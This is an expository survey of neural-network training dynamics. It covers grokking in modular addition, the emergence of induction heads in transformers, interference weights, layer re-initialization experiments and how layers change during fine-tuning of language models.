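Accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changes for thousands of passes, so it doesn't show how the weights are changing. A progress measure is a quantity that improves smoothly before such a sudden change. Nanda and colleagues defined two, both based on the five frequencies of the finished network. They calculated the restricted loss by keeping only those frequencies in the output scores, and the excluded loss by removing them and measuring the loss on the training pairs. If the excluded loss rises, the network has begun to use the waves even for sums it had memorized.

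| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Loss on unseen pairs | high | high | drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |

The network builds the wave method gradually, and most of it is in place before accuracy on unseen pairs improves. That accuracy jumps when weight decay removes the memorized answers. The sum of squared weights falls during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup. From all five random starts, the network finished memorizing after about 1,400 passes, but the later phases came at different times. Because the measures use the frequencies of the finished network, researchers can calculate them only after training. Nanda and colleagues say they have no theory that predicts when the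 jump will come.

Training went somewhat differently in the two-layer network that He and colleagues trained on 75 percent of the pairs. During memorization, accuracy on the other pairs rose to about 70 percent, but only because the network treats a + b and b + a alike. It failed completely on pairs that were missing from the training data in both orders. By the end of memorization, one frequency already stood out in each unit among noisy remnants of the others. The loss on unseen pairs then fell sharply because weight decay was removing the weaker frequencies, even though the weights were still growing overall. The total size of the weights shrank only after about 10,000 steps, during a slow final cleanup.

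### Square waves and early structure

Swaroop (2026) disputes the shape of the waves in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*. In networks with 256 ReLU units and p = 97, the input weights of most units formed something close to a square wave, jumping between two nearly constant values with intermediate weights only where the sign changed. A perfect square wave contains waves at three and five times its main frequency, with 33 and 20 percent of the main wave's strength. In Swaroop's widest networks, these figures reached 22 and 7 percent, so the corners were still somewhat rounded.

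The square shape appeared only with ReLU units. Swaroop also built networks by hand, with random phases and no training. With 128 ReLU units, those with square input waves answered 80 percent of sums correctly, compared with 75 percent for cosine waves. With squaring units, cosine waves did better. The networks in both studies use largely the same method. Swaroop's networks have separate input weights for the two numbers, and the output phase is the sum of the two input phases. In He and colleagues' network, both numbers use the same weights, so the output phase is twice the input phase.

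Swaroop's second finding concerns timing. He saved each network when it first reached 99 percent accuracy on its training pairs, took the strongest frequency and the phases from each unit, and replaced the weights with ideal waves. He did the same with finished networks, including some that he had trained with 30 percent wrong labels. The accuracies on unseen pairs were:

| Network | As trained | Rebuilt with cosine waves | Rebuilt with square input waves |
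|---|---|---|---|
| After memorization, correct labels | 0% | 81.0% | 85.2% |
| After full training, correct labels | 99.98% | 99.96% | 99.92% |
| After full training, 30% wrong labels | 0.40% | 94.3% | 95.8% |

The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 percent accuracy, so the frequencies and phases must come from training. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens a method the network has already learned. But the procedure gives every unit a single clean wave of equal strength and sets all biases to zero, which supplies much of the solution. When he kept the strengths and biases from the memorization stage, accuracy dropped to between 37 and 63 percent. The procedure's success, like a linear probe's, does not show that the network uses the information, so it is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that their transformer did not yet rely on its final frequencies when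 memorization ended.

### Why training finds waves at all

The fact that waves can solve modular addition does not explain why gradient descent finds them. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object that He and colleagues' analysis assumes waves are the right description, because it splits the weights into waves from the start. They start instead from the statistics of the training data. When the weights are small, the main part of the gradient for a number x depends on which second numbers and answers appear with it. Since the answer for a second number y is always y + x, the table of these combinations is a matrix that shifts any list by x places, wrapping around at the end.

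Shifting a wave changes only its phase, which means waves are eigenvectors of every shift matrix. A wave in the weights therefore produces gradients only at its own frequency, so the frequencies develop separately. The waves come from the data, much as the linear network's modes came from its table of items and properties.

Wang and colleagues' equations also give weight decay a second role, as a threshold for growth. In the simplest case, where a unit's two input waves and its output wave are aligned and all have strength b, the equation is

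db/dt = Cb² − λb

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and C is a constant set by the data and the activation function. The wave grows only if b starts above λ/C. With C = 1 and λ = 0.009, a wave that starts at 0.010 grows and one that starts at 0.008 dies out.

The researchers varied λ in networks whose training data included 10 percent wrong labels:

| Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|
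| 0 | fitted all training pairs, including the wrong labels, and failed on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | nearly 100 percent on both training and unseen pairs |
| 0.0005 | generalized and ignored the wrong labels |
| 0.001 | failed to learn |

With weight decay, most units shrank towards zero, and the few that grew had weights close to a single frequency. The derivation assumes small weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero, which the ReLU is not. It therefore explains how waves emerge early in training in networks with smooth units, but not why Swaroop's ReLU networks learned square waves.

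### Why generalization comes late

One explanation attributes the delay to the overall size of the weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites experiments in which Ziming Liu and colleagues produced or eliminated grokking by changing the size of the starting weights. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization, and took much longer when the weight decay was weaker. But a network can generalize without its weights shrinking overall, since He and colleagues' network improved on unseen pairs while its weights were growing. Thilak and colleagues have argued that grokking can occur even without explicit regularization, because of instabilities in optimizers such as Adam.

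Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that memorization and the general method compete on efficiency. Both can give the right answer a high score, and weight decay favours whichever does so with smaller weights. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights, while the general method needs the same weights for any number of examples. Below some critical amount of data, weight decay should therefore favour memorization. They predicted that a network that has grokked should lose its general ability if training continues on too little data (ungrokking), and that near the critical amount a network should generalize late and only partly (semi-grokking). *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that experiments confirmed both predictions. This supports the proposal more strongly than a fit to known curves would, although efficiency alone does not explain why the general method consists of waves.

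Other researchers, including Kumar and colleagues, describe grokking as a shift from lazy training to feature learning. On this account, the network first fits the training pairs with nearly fixed random features and later develops useful ones. This overlaps with the explanation based on weight size, because large starting weights tend to make training lazy. The results of He and colleagues fit the lazy-training account less well, because the phases in their network became roughly aligned and each unit's weights became much more concentrated on one frequency during memorization. Swaroop's results are inconclusive because his procedure discards the strength of each wave, so it could recover even a weak wave in weights that had barely moved.

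### Other arithmetic, and language

Whether waves describe the network clearly depends on the task. In *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, Xu (2026) trained two-layer transformers on several operations with p = 97. During training, he compared 20 successive updates of the attention weights to find the directions that dominated them. In all 12 runs that grokked, a few of these directions separated from the rest. When he trained on the same four operations without weight decay, none did. He then moved the weights slightly along each direction and measured which input pairs this affected most.

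The pattern of affected pairs followed a single frequency for addition. For multiplication, it did so only after Xu renumbered the inputs as powers of a fixed number, which turns multiplication into addition. With p = 5, for example, 2 × 4 is 2¹ × 2² = 2³ = 8, which leaves a remainder of 3. Subtraction needed several frequencies. For a² + b², no single set of waves fit the pattern, and combinations of the waves for addition and multiplication explained only 16 percent of it. The directions were spread almost evenly over the attention heads. Sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activity into interpretable features, did not reveal them.

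Language lacks most of the features that made modular addition easy to interpret. Researchers could test all 12,769 inputs, and the circular arrangement of the numbers gave them a mathematical basis in which to look for structure. Language has no equivalent of shifting one input and the answer by the same amount, which turns every correct sum into another correct one. Nanda and colleagues warn that larger models use many more and larger circuits, that their own analysis required a lot of manual work, and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Grokking also depends on limited training data. When they gave the network enough training pairs, the losses on training and unseen pairs fell together, without the long delay.

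## Attention heads that learn to copy from context

Language models contain at least one small computation, copying from context, that researchers can trace from the weights to the behaviour. When part of a text repeats, a trained model predicts the repetition, even if the sequence never occurred in its training data. The weights stay fixed while the model processes the text, so training must have produced a general method for copying. In many models this method appears early in training and quite suddenly, so it is a good case for studying whether sudden changes in behaviour come from sudden changes in weights.

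### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix converts each token into a vector, and many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. Each layer of a transformer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

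Because the layers only add to the residual stream, one vector can hold several pieces of information in different directions, such as the token, its position and the results of earlier layers. The feed-forward layers, which consist of ordinary hidden units, process each position separately. Only the attention heads move information from one position to another. Each head has four matrices, called query, key, value and output. To update position t, the head computes a score for that position and every earlier one:

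score(t, s) = (W_Q xₜ) · (W_K xₛ)

Here xₜ and xₛ are the residual streams at the two positions. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their sum, which gives shares a(t, s) that add up to 1. The head then adds this to the residual stream at position t:

Σₛ a(t, s) W_O W_V xₛ

The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions the head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The shares are often called attention weights, but they are part of the network's activity. They change with every text, while the four matrices change only during training.

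### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

If each word in "Mrs Dursley met Mrs" is one token, the model can predict "Dursley" as the next token using two heads in different layers.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer attends mostly to the position just before the current one. At "Dursley", it reads the vector for "Mrs" and adds a transformed copy to the residual stream. The residual stream at "Dursley" then represents both the word itself and, in another direction, the fact that "Mrs" came before it.

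An induction head in a later layer uses these marks. At the second "Mrs", its query matches keys marked "preceded by Mrs", and only "Dursley" has that mark. If that position scores 5 and the other three score 0, "Dursley" receives 98 percent of the attention. The value and output matrices then copy "Dursley" to the last position as a vector that raises its score as the next token.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head as one that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to tokens that followed earlier copies of the current one and raises the score of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, memorized knowledge of which words often occur together can't explain this behaviour.

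### When the ability appears

Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in prediction from having more preceding text, by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. For a large model, this was perhaps the first 1 or 2 percent of the run. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump.

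The predictions changed in ways consistent with copying. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine layers in general. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the previous token's key, in a proportion learned during training. This let induction heads form without a previous-token head in an earlier layer. One-layer models, which normally gain little in-context learning, now acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers also removed individual heads from trained models in more than 50,000 tests. In small models without feed-forward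 layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads.

They rated their best evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with feed-forward layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

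The evidence for the large models includes no removal experiments and only 15 snapshots of training, so the two changes could have been further apart in time than they seem.

Researchers later removed induction heads from somewhat larger language models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing all of them reduced predictions on artificial sequences to chance level in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse after the removal but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. These experiments used trained models and a task that rewards copying. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) points out that induction heads alone cannot explain in-context learning when the text does not contain the answer to copy.

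### Weight matrices as memories

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) treats each matrix as an associative memory that stores the matches these heads need. The matrix is a sum of outer products, each linking one input vector to one output vector. Gradient descent leaves the same kind of sum in any linear layer.

Suppose a matrix has to store that h follows t, e follows h, and t follows e. If the three letters have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), in the order t, h, e, the matrix is

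W = u_h u_tᵀ + u_e u_hᵀ + u_t u_eᵀ

Multiplying W by u_t returns u_h. The score for letter j after letter i is uⱼ · Wuᵢ, which is 1 for the three stored pairs and 0 for all others. (To keep the example short, each letter has the same vector as input and output.)

The vectors don't have to be orthogonal. Three vectors of length one can point 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. The same sum then gives a score of 1.5 for the stored pairs and −0.75 for the others. The right letter still gets the highest score, so a matrix with only four entries has stored three associations. Random vectors in many dimensions overlap much less, typically by about 0.09 in the 128 dimensions that Bietti and colleagues used.

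The task combined general knowledge with copying. The network received sequences of characters whose order mostly followed the statistics of Shakespeare's text. But within each sequence, the same character always followed a given trigger character, and this pairing changed from one sequence to the next. When the trigger characters were the same in all sequences, an ordinary two-layer transformer predicted the paired characters after their first occurrence with more than 99 percent accuracy, while a one-layer transformer reached about 55 percent.

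The researchers then simplified the network. They left the embeddings, the unembedding matrix, the first layer's value and output matrices and the second layer's value matrix at their random starting values, and replaced the query matrices with the identity. Four matrices remained to be trained:

| Trained matrix | Associations it has to store |
|---|---|
| First-layer key | each position with the one before it |
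| Second-layer key | each character with its own "preceded by" mark |
| Second-layer output | each copied character with its score as the next character |
| Feed-forward | each character with its usual successors |

The circuit still uses the random matrices. Multiplying a character's vector by a large random matrix turns it in a new direction that is almost orthogonal to the original and can serve as the "preceded by" mark. Training only has to adjust the second-layer key matrix to match each mark to its character. The experiment shows that the random matrices can stay random, although training changes them too in an ordinary transformer.

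To find the order in which the matrices learn, the researchers removed the feed-forward layer and froze different matrices for the first 300 steps. The key matrices learned nothing until the second-layer output matrix had learned its associations, which it could do by itself. At the start, the heads spread their attention almost evenly, so the copied signal is a blurred average of the whole sequence. That average always contains the correct character, while the others appear no more often than usual. Over many sequences, this is enough for the output matrix to link each character to its own score. Bietti and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified setting, three gradient steps can build the whole circuit if they train the second-layer output matrix first, then the second-layer key matrix, then the first-layer key matrix.

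When all four matrices trained together, the network first learned which characters usually follow which. The second-layer output matrix also improved early, but predictions of the paired characters improved only slightly until the key matrices had improved too.

### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on a network's activity during training. Their two-layer transformer received two labeled images of handwritten characters, then a third image that matched one of them, and had to give the matching label. The labels were assigned at random in every sequence, so memorizing them did not help. Accuracy first stayed at about 50 percent, with the network choosing between the two labels it had been given. Then the loss dropped and accuracy rose to 99.99 percent.

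All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some degree like induction heads. Removing the strongest after training reduced accuracy by only about 1 percent, and removing any other made almost no difference. The strongest head alone reached about 98 percent accuracy, as did the other seven together. Removing heads one at a time would not have revealed this redundancy. Any one of the eight could also learn the task if the researchers switched off the other seven from the start of training, but learning took longer.

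To find out why the loss drops so suddenly, Singh and colleagues trained the network with a single second-layer head and clamped parts of the computation. From the first training step, they replaced each clamped part's activity with the correct result, so the network had to learn only the remaining parts.

| Clamped part | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
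| Attention to the previous token | similar plateau and drop |
| The whole previous-token operation | sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| The previous-token operation and copying | close to a smooth exponential decline |
| The previous-token operation and matching | smooth exponential decline |

They conclude that the sudden drop comes from three parts, each learned smoothly when the others already work: marking each token with the one before it, matching, and copying. Earlier work focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

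The plateau arises as it does in deep linear networks, where small weights in one layer slow learning in the others. Suppose the output is the product abc of three weights, the target is 1, and each weight starts at 0.1. Under gradient descent on half the squared error, the product takes a time of about 9.1 to reach one half. Clamping c at 1 shortens this to about 2.3, and clamping both b and c at 1 shortens it to about 0.6 and removes the plateau.

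The separation also explained why the drop came later with more image classes or more labels. More classes made matching slower to learn, and more labels did the same for copying. These results are causal evidence about how the parts interact during training, but they come from a small network trained on an artificial task.

### How heads become different

Heads in the same layer start with the same architecture and similar random weights but often develop different roles. Some researchers track this process with the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. For small ε, the volume of weight settings near the trained one whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A low λ means that the weights have more freedom, which researchers interpret as a simpler solution.

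With a single weight w and a loss of w², reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the allowed range from ±0.1 to ±0.01, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the range shrinks only from ±0.32 to ±0.1, and λ is 1/4. If the loss doesn't depend on w at all, λ is 0. The curvature at w = 0 is zero in the last two cases, so a measure based on curvature would give the same value for both.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) introduced a version of the local learning coefficient that varies only the weights of one component. In two-layer transformers, this measure followed similar curves for different heads early in training, and the curves then separated by type of head. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study of a simpler attention model, found that some heads diverged further from the average direction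 when the model had more heads.

Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, connected the coefficient to visible changes in the weights. They trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to sort ten different numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, the query and key matrices directed attention to the smallest number in the list that was larger than the current one, and the value and output matrices copied it.

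The network learned to sort within about a hundred steps, while the loss fell and the coefficient rose. For a time, the two heads copied overlapping sets of numbers, and the loss and coefficient stayed roughly constant. The heads then divided the numbers into separate ranges, and both measures decreased. This division also happened without weight decay, though it was weaker and noisier. The ranks of the products of the heads' matrices fell during training too, but they were a poor indicator of what the network had learned. In a version without normalization layers, these ranks fell sharply while accuracy was only 20 percent, whereas the coefficient began to fall only when the heads divided the numbers.

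The training data influenced which roles developed. When the average gap between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists was 2.2 instead of 4.7, one head's ranges slowly shrank until it switched to copy-suppression, lowering the scores of the numbers that the other head copied. Removing the suppressing head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly. This evidence for the data's influence is causal, because the researchers changed the data directly. The evidence that networks tend towards solutions with a low coefficient is weaker, because the researchers only observed the coefficient falling as the roles changed. They also set the boundaries between stages partly by eye.

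### Useful weights and interference

A strong link between two tokens in the weights may not reflect anything useful. In the example with three vectors in a plane, suppose the matrix is u_h u_tᵀ, which stores only that h follows t. The score for e after e is still (−0.5)(−0.5) = 0.25, only because the vectors overlap.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson of Anthropic looked for such links in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. Its residual stream has 256 dimensions for a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They multiplied the trained matrices to get virtual weights, which give the direct effect of one token, position or feature on another or on an output score. The features came from a transcoder, a separate network they trained to imitate the feed-forward layer using more interpretable units. The model's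 2.9 million parameters expanded into about 331 million virtual weights.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output is to "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model completes the word ACETYLCHOLINE, this weight raises the score of "utions" after "IN", but other paths outweigh it and the correct "E" still scores well.

Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate useful weights from interference. Effectiveness is how much a virtual weight changes the output probabilities on average over the data. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Large virtual weights could be helpful, harmful or have almost no effect, but the most effective ones were overwhelmingly helpful. Removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01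 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07.

In a random sample, about 48 percent of virtual weights were helpful on average, so even this tiny model has at least tens of millions of helpful ones. Removing a virtual weight tests its effect on behaviour, but a virtual weight is a product of several matrices, so deleting a single trained weight can't remove it. The measurements also come from a single finished model, so they don't show when in training the interference arose.

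### Abrupt behaviour and gradual weights

A sudden gain in ability can be an effect of how the ability is measured. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a dispute about this. Some researchers attribute such jumps to measures like accuracy, which may not change until performance passes a threshold, while others have found jumps with continuous measures too. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning from the loss, which has no such threshold, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the jump they found.

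But the softmax inside an attention head can turn steady growth in the weights into a much less steady change in activity. If one matching position competes with 255 others that all score 0, its share of the attention depends on its own score as follows:

| Score of the matching position | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 3% | 18% | 61% | 92% |

Multiplying several parts together has a similar effect. In the example with three weights, each weight has already covered 40 percent of its distance when the product reaches 10 percent of its target. The weights also speed up, to about 33 times their initial rate, so one cannot assume that they change at a steady rate.

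The experiments show that important weight changes can come before behaviour improves. In Bietti and colleagues' network, the second-layer output matrix acquired many of its associations while the network still copied poorly. In the list-sorting network, one head could change from copying to suppression with little effect on accuracy.

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that when a modified two-layer transformer is trained on a minimal copying task, its weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace of all possible weight settings. In experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head. The time until it emerged grew roughly with the square of the context length. This may be because both heads start by spreading their attention evenly, so doubling the context halves the attention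 each gives to the right position.

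## Networks with single layers reset to their starting values

In the copying circuit, researchers knew which matrices had to learn what. Nobody knows this for most deep networks, so researchers start with a coarser question about which layers need to keep their trained weights. They reset one layer to its starting weights and measure how many more mistakes the network makes.

### Two ways to undo a layer's training

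In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer saved the random starting weights of many image classifiers, trained the networks, and then altered one layer at a time. They either returned the layer to its own starting weights (re-initialization) or gave it new random weights from the same distribution (re-randomization). The other layers kept their trained weights, and the networks received no further training.

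Zhang and colleagues called a layer critical if resetting it to its starting values clearly raised the error on new images. They called the other layers "ambient" in a May 2019 version of the paper and "robust" in the published version (2022). They set no fixed threshold because most layers plainly belonged to one group or the other.

Their simplest network had three hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and learned to recognize the handwritten digits of MNIST. Replacing any one layer's trained weights with new random ones reduced the network's accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting the first layer to its starting weights also reduced accuracy severely, but resetting any single later layer barely affected it.

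Resetting a layer to its original random weights works better than giving it new ones because the trained layer still contains the original weights. Its matrix is W₀ + ΔW, and the layers above have adapted to both parts. Suppose training added a vector to the layer's response to a typical input, half as long as the original response and orthogonal to it. After a reset, the response would have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the trained one. With new random weights, the similarity would be near zero. The recurrent networks that failed when Schuessler and colleagues shuffled their starting weights depended on those weights similarly.

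A network can therefore still use a robust layer. Random weights mix a layer's inputs but can preserve most of the differences between them, so the trained layers can use its output.

### Which layers were critical

When Zhang and colleagues made the fully connected networks wider, the later layers became more robust to being reset. The effect was weaker on CIFAR-10, which is consistent with its photographs being harder to classify than digits. The researchers conclude that a large network on an easy task relies on only a few critical layers. If a share of the weights can be reset to their random starting values without harming performance, the network has fewer effective parameters than its size suggests. That could help explain why very large networks generalize, although the formal guarantees that count parameters are usually too loose to be informative for such networks.

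In VGG networks, which are plain stacks of convolutional layers, the early layers were again critical and the late ones robust, but more layers were critical than in the digit network. ResNets consist of several stages of residual blocks, each of which adds its input to its output. Their critical blocks were spread over the whole network, typically at the start of a stage. The activity changes size there, so the path that carries the input past the block has its own weights. In the other blocks, this path passes the input on unchanged, and many of these blocks tolerated even new random weights. On ImageNet, more of these blocks became critical, especially in the small ResNet-18.

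Zhang and colleagues also trained networks in which every block except the first of each stage stayed at its random starting weights, and networks without those blocks. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified. The figures for a single reset are averages over the same blocks.

| Dataset and network | Fully trained | One block reset | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed |
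|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-152 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% | 41.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% | 41.5% |

In the frozen version of ResNet-152, 46 of the 50 blocks kept their random starting values, yet the network made few additional errors on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 had clearly lower error with its random blocks than with those blocks removed, but ResNet-50 had higher error, so random layers are not always useful. Removing the random blocks gives the same error at both depths because it leaves only the first block of each stage, which makes the two networks identical.

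Resetting all the robust blocks together after training did far more damage than freezing them from the start. The remaining layers can adapt to frozen blocks during training, but the small disturbances from resetting blocks afterward add up. If each of 46 blocks shifts the activity by 10 percent of its length in an independent direction, the total shift is about 10 × √46, or 68 percent. Resetting only every other block was much less harmful, so up to about half of the layers could be reset together.

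Most of these networks were trained without batch normalization or weight decay, which raised their error on ImageNet by up to ten percentage points. The layers still differed markedly when the researchers added both.

### How far the weights moved

How far a layer's weights move during training is an unreliable guide to whether the layer is critical. Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of resetting layers with two measures of how far the weights had moved from their starting values, the typical change per weight and the largest change of any single weight. In the digit network, neither was obviously related to a layer's importance. In VGG-16, the typical change was larger in critical layers, but some weights in the robust top layers also moved far. In ResNet-50, the relation was weak, and it became unclear with batch normalization and weight decay. The researchers judged these relations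 from colour maps and gave no correlation coefficients, so distance may still be of some use.

Layers can also move away from their starting weights and then partway back. In some ResNets with batch normalization, returning a layer to its weights after the first pass through the data did more harm than returning it to its random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, some layers were further from their starting weights after that first pass than at the end of training, so their final distance does not show how far they had moved.

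Agrawal and colleagues calculated relative weight change separately for each pass through the data, so it includes detours, but it has other problems. In their first experiments, later layers generally changed more than early ones, with exceptions on easy tasks. The last layers of VGG-19 changed least when the network learned to recognize digits or items of clothing. *WeightScale*, a follow-up by Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2021), used the Adam optimizer and deeper networks. In ResNet-50, later layers changed less than early ones on CIFAR-10 but more on CIFAR-100. The researchers again attributed the difference to task difficulty, but did not test this by resetting or freezing layers.

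Weights within a network also move by unequal amounts. Sinha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Introspection*, plotted the difference between the final and initial value of every weight in networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Most weights had barely moved, while a very small group had moved far, usually in a consistent direction.

Sinha and colleagues used this regularity to speed up training. They trained a small network to predict a weight's future value from four earlier ones, then used it to move all the weights of other networks forward at a few points during training. A CIFAR-10 classifier reached 85.7 percent accuracy in about 28,000 steps instead of 40,000. Accuracy sometimes fell just after a jump because the small network predicted each weight separately, without accounting for how the weights work together. The experiment shows that weights follow predictable paths, but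 not that the few large changes contain what the network learned, because the researchers never undid the many small ones. In a wide layer, small changes can add up to a large effect.

### Which movements lowered the loss

Loss change allocation measures how much each movement contributed to learning. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, start from the fact that a small change in a weight alters the loss by the gradient times the change. Added up over all weights i and all steps t, these products give the total change in the loss:

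L(end) − L(start) ≈ Σₜ Σᵢ gᵢ(t) Δθᵢ(t)

Here Δθᵢ is the movement of weight i and gᵢ is its gradient over the whole training set. The researchers also calculated gradients partway through each step to make the sum more accurate. A negative contribution means that the weight helped lower the loss. A weight that moves where its gradient is zero contributes nothing, however far it moves. Later movement can also cancel earlier progress. If the loss is w² and w moves from 1 to −1, the first half of the path contributes −1 and the second half +1, so the weight moves by 2 with no net effect on the loss.

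Such cancellation is common. In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, only 50.7 percent of the weights changed in a way that lowered the loss in an average step, and a weight changed direction about every seven steps. Over the whole run, the changes to the first and last layers raised the loss on net, a result that was statistically significant over ten runs. The changes to all the layers between them lowered it.

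Lan and colleagues tested whether the network would do better without these movements. Freezing the first layer at its random starting weights left performance about the same, because the neighbouring layers then did less to reduce the loss. Freezing the last layer improved the loss on both training and test images. In the ResNets of Zhang and colleagues, too, the last layer could be reset to its starting weights with little harm to performance, but not to new random ones. The layers below can apparently learn to produce activity that suits a random output layer, as long as that layer stays the same.

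The last layer's updates seem to hurt because they come too late. The momentum setting in these runs averages over gradients that are nine steps old on average, and the other layers change in the meantime. When Lan and colleagues reduced momentum in only the last layer, so that its updates relied on more recent gradients, it began to lower the loss, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the reduction in momentum. However, neighbouring layers then did worse. Some of the other networks they tested did not have this problem, so it is not a general reason to freeze the last layer.

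### Which layers settle first

Another way to compare layers is by when they reach their final representations. According to Lan and colleagues, Maithra Raghu and colleagues reported in 2017 that layers closer to the input do so first. Morcos and colleagues checked this by comparing each layer during training with its final state.

Layers settle in this order partly because each one takes its input from the layers below it. If the first layer stops responding to colour, the second layer can no longer distinguish inputs by colour, even if its own weights have not changed. A late layer's activity can therefore settle only when the layers below it have settled, or when its own weights compensate for their changes. Its weights may have stopped changing long before its activity settles.

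Lan and colleagues found no such bottom-up order in how much each layer lowered the loss. They looked for peaks, the single steps at which each layer lowered it most. In a three-layer network trained on digits, an average of 9.4 of the 20 largest peaks for each digit fell on the same step in all three layers. When they randomly shifted each layer's record by up to two steps, the average was 0.4. Layers can learn on the same steps and still finish at different times, so this result is compatible with bottom-up settling.

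The reset test can give different results from all of these measures. A layer may lower the loss early in training but become dispensable once other layers have learned the same thing. A layer may also be necessary even though its weights barely change. In the kernel limit of wide networks, the learned part of the output is a sum of contributions from all the layers, so resetting one layer removes its contribution even though its weights have hardly moved.

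### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning means training a network further on a new task, so the starting weights already contain what it learned before. Researchers have often observed that later layers change more than earlier ones during fine-tuning. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this in 240 runs with 15 language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models included transformers and two other designs, the state-space model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV.

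Billa recorded the responses to 290 fixed inputs at seven depths before and after fine-tuning. At each depth, he rotated one set of responses to match the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference, known as the Procrustes distance. It runs from 0 for identical patterns to √2 for unrelated ones. A positive slope of this distance against depth means the representation changed more at depths nearer the output.

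The slope was positive in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. Two of the five training set-ups made a positive slope more likely, because one froze the lower half of the layers and one gave lower layers smaller learning rates. But the slope was also positive in 113 of the 114 runs that used the other three set-ups.

The share of the change that occurred at the last of the seven depths depended on the architecture. Measured with CKA, it was 98 to 100 percent in GPT-2 and OPT, 47 percent in Pythia and 41 percent in BERT-base. The values near 100 percent may be partly due to the measure, because CKA can miss changes in the weaker directions of a representation. In eight of nine models, the slope tended to be steeper when the gradients of the new objective differed more from those of the original one.

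Later layers may change more simply because they receive larger updates. To test this, Billa rescaled the updates so that at every step each layer changed by 0.1 percent of the length of its weights. The results depended partly on how the layers are built. In sequential blocks, the feed-forward part processes the result of the attention heads, while in parallel blocks both read the same input. The table shows some of the slopes:

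| Model | Blocks | New objective | Ordinary training | Equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | predict hidden words | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | predict the next token | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | SimCSE | 0.85 | −0.01 |
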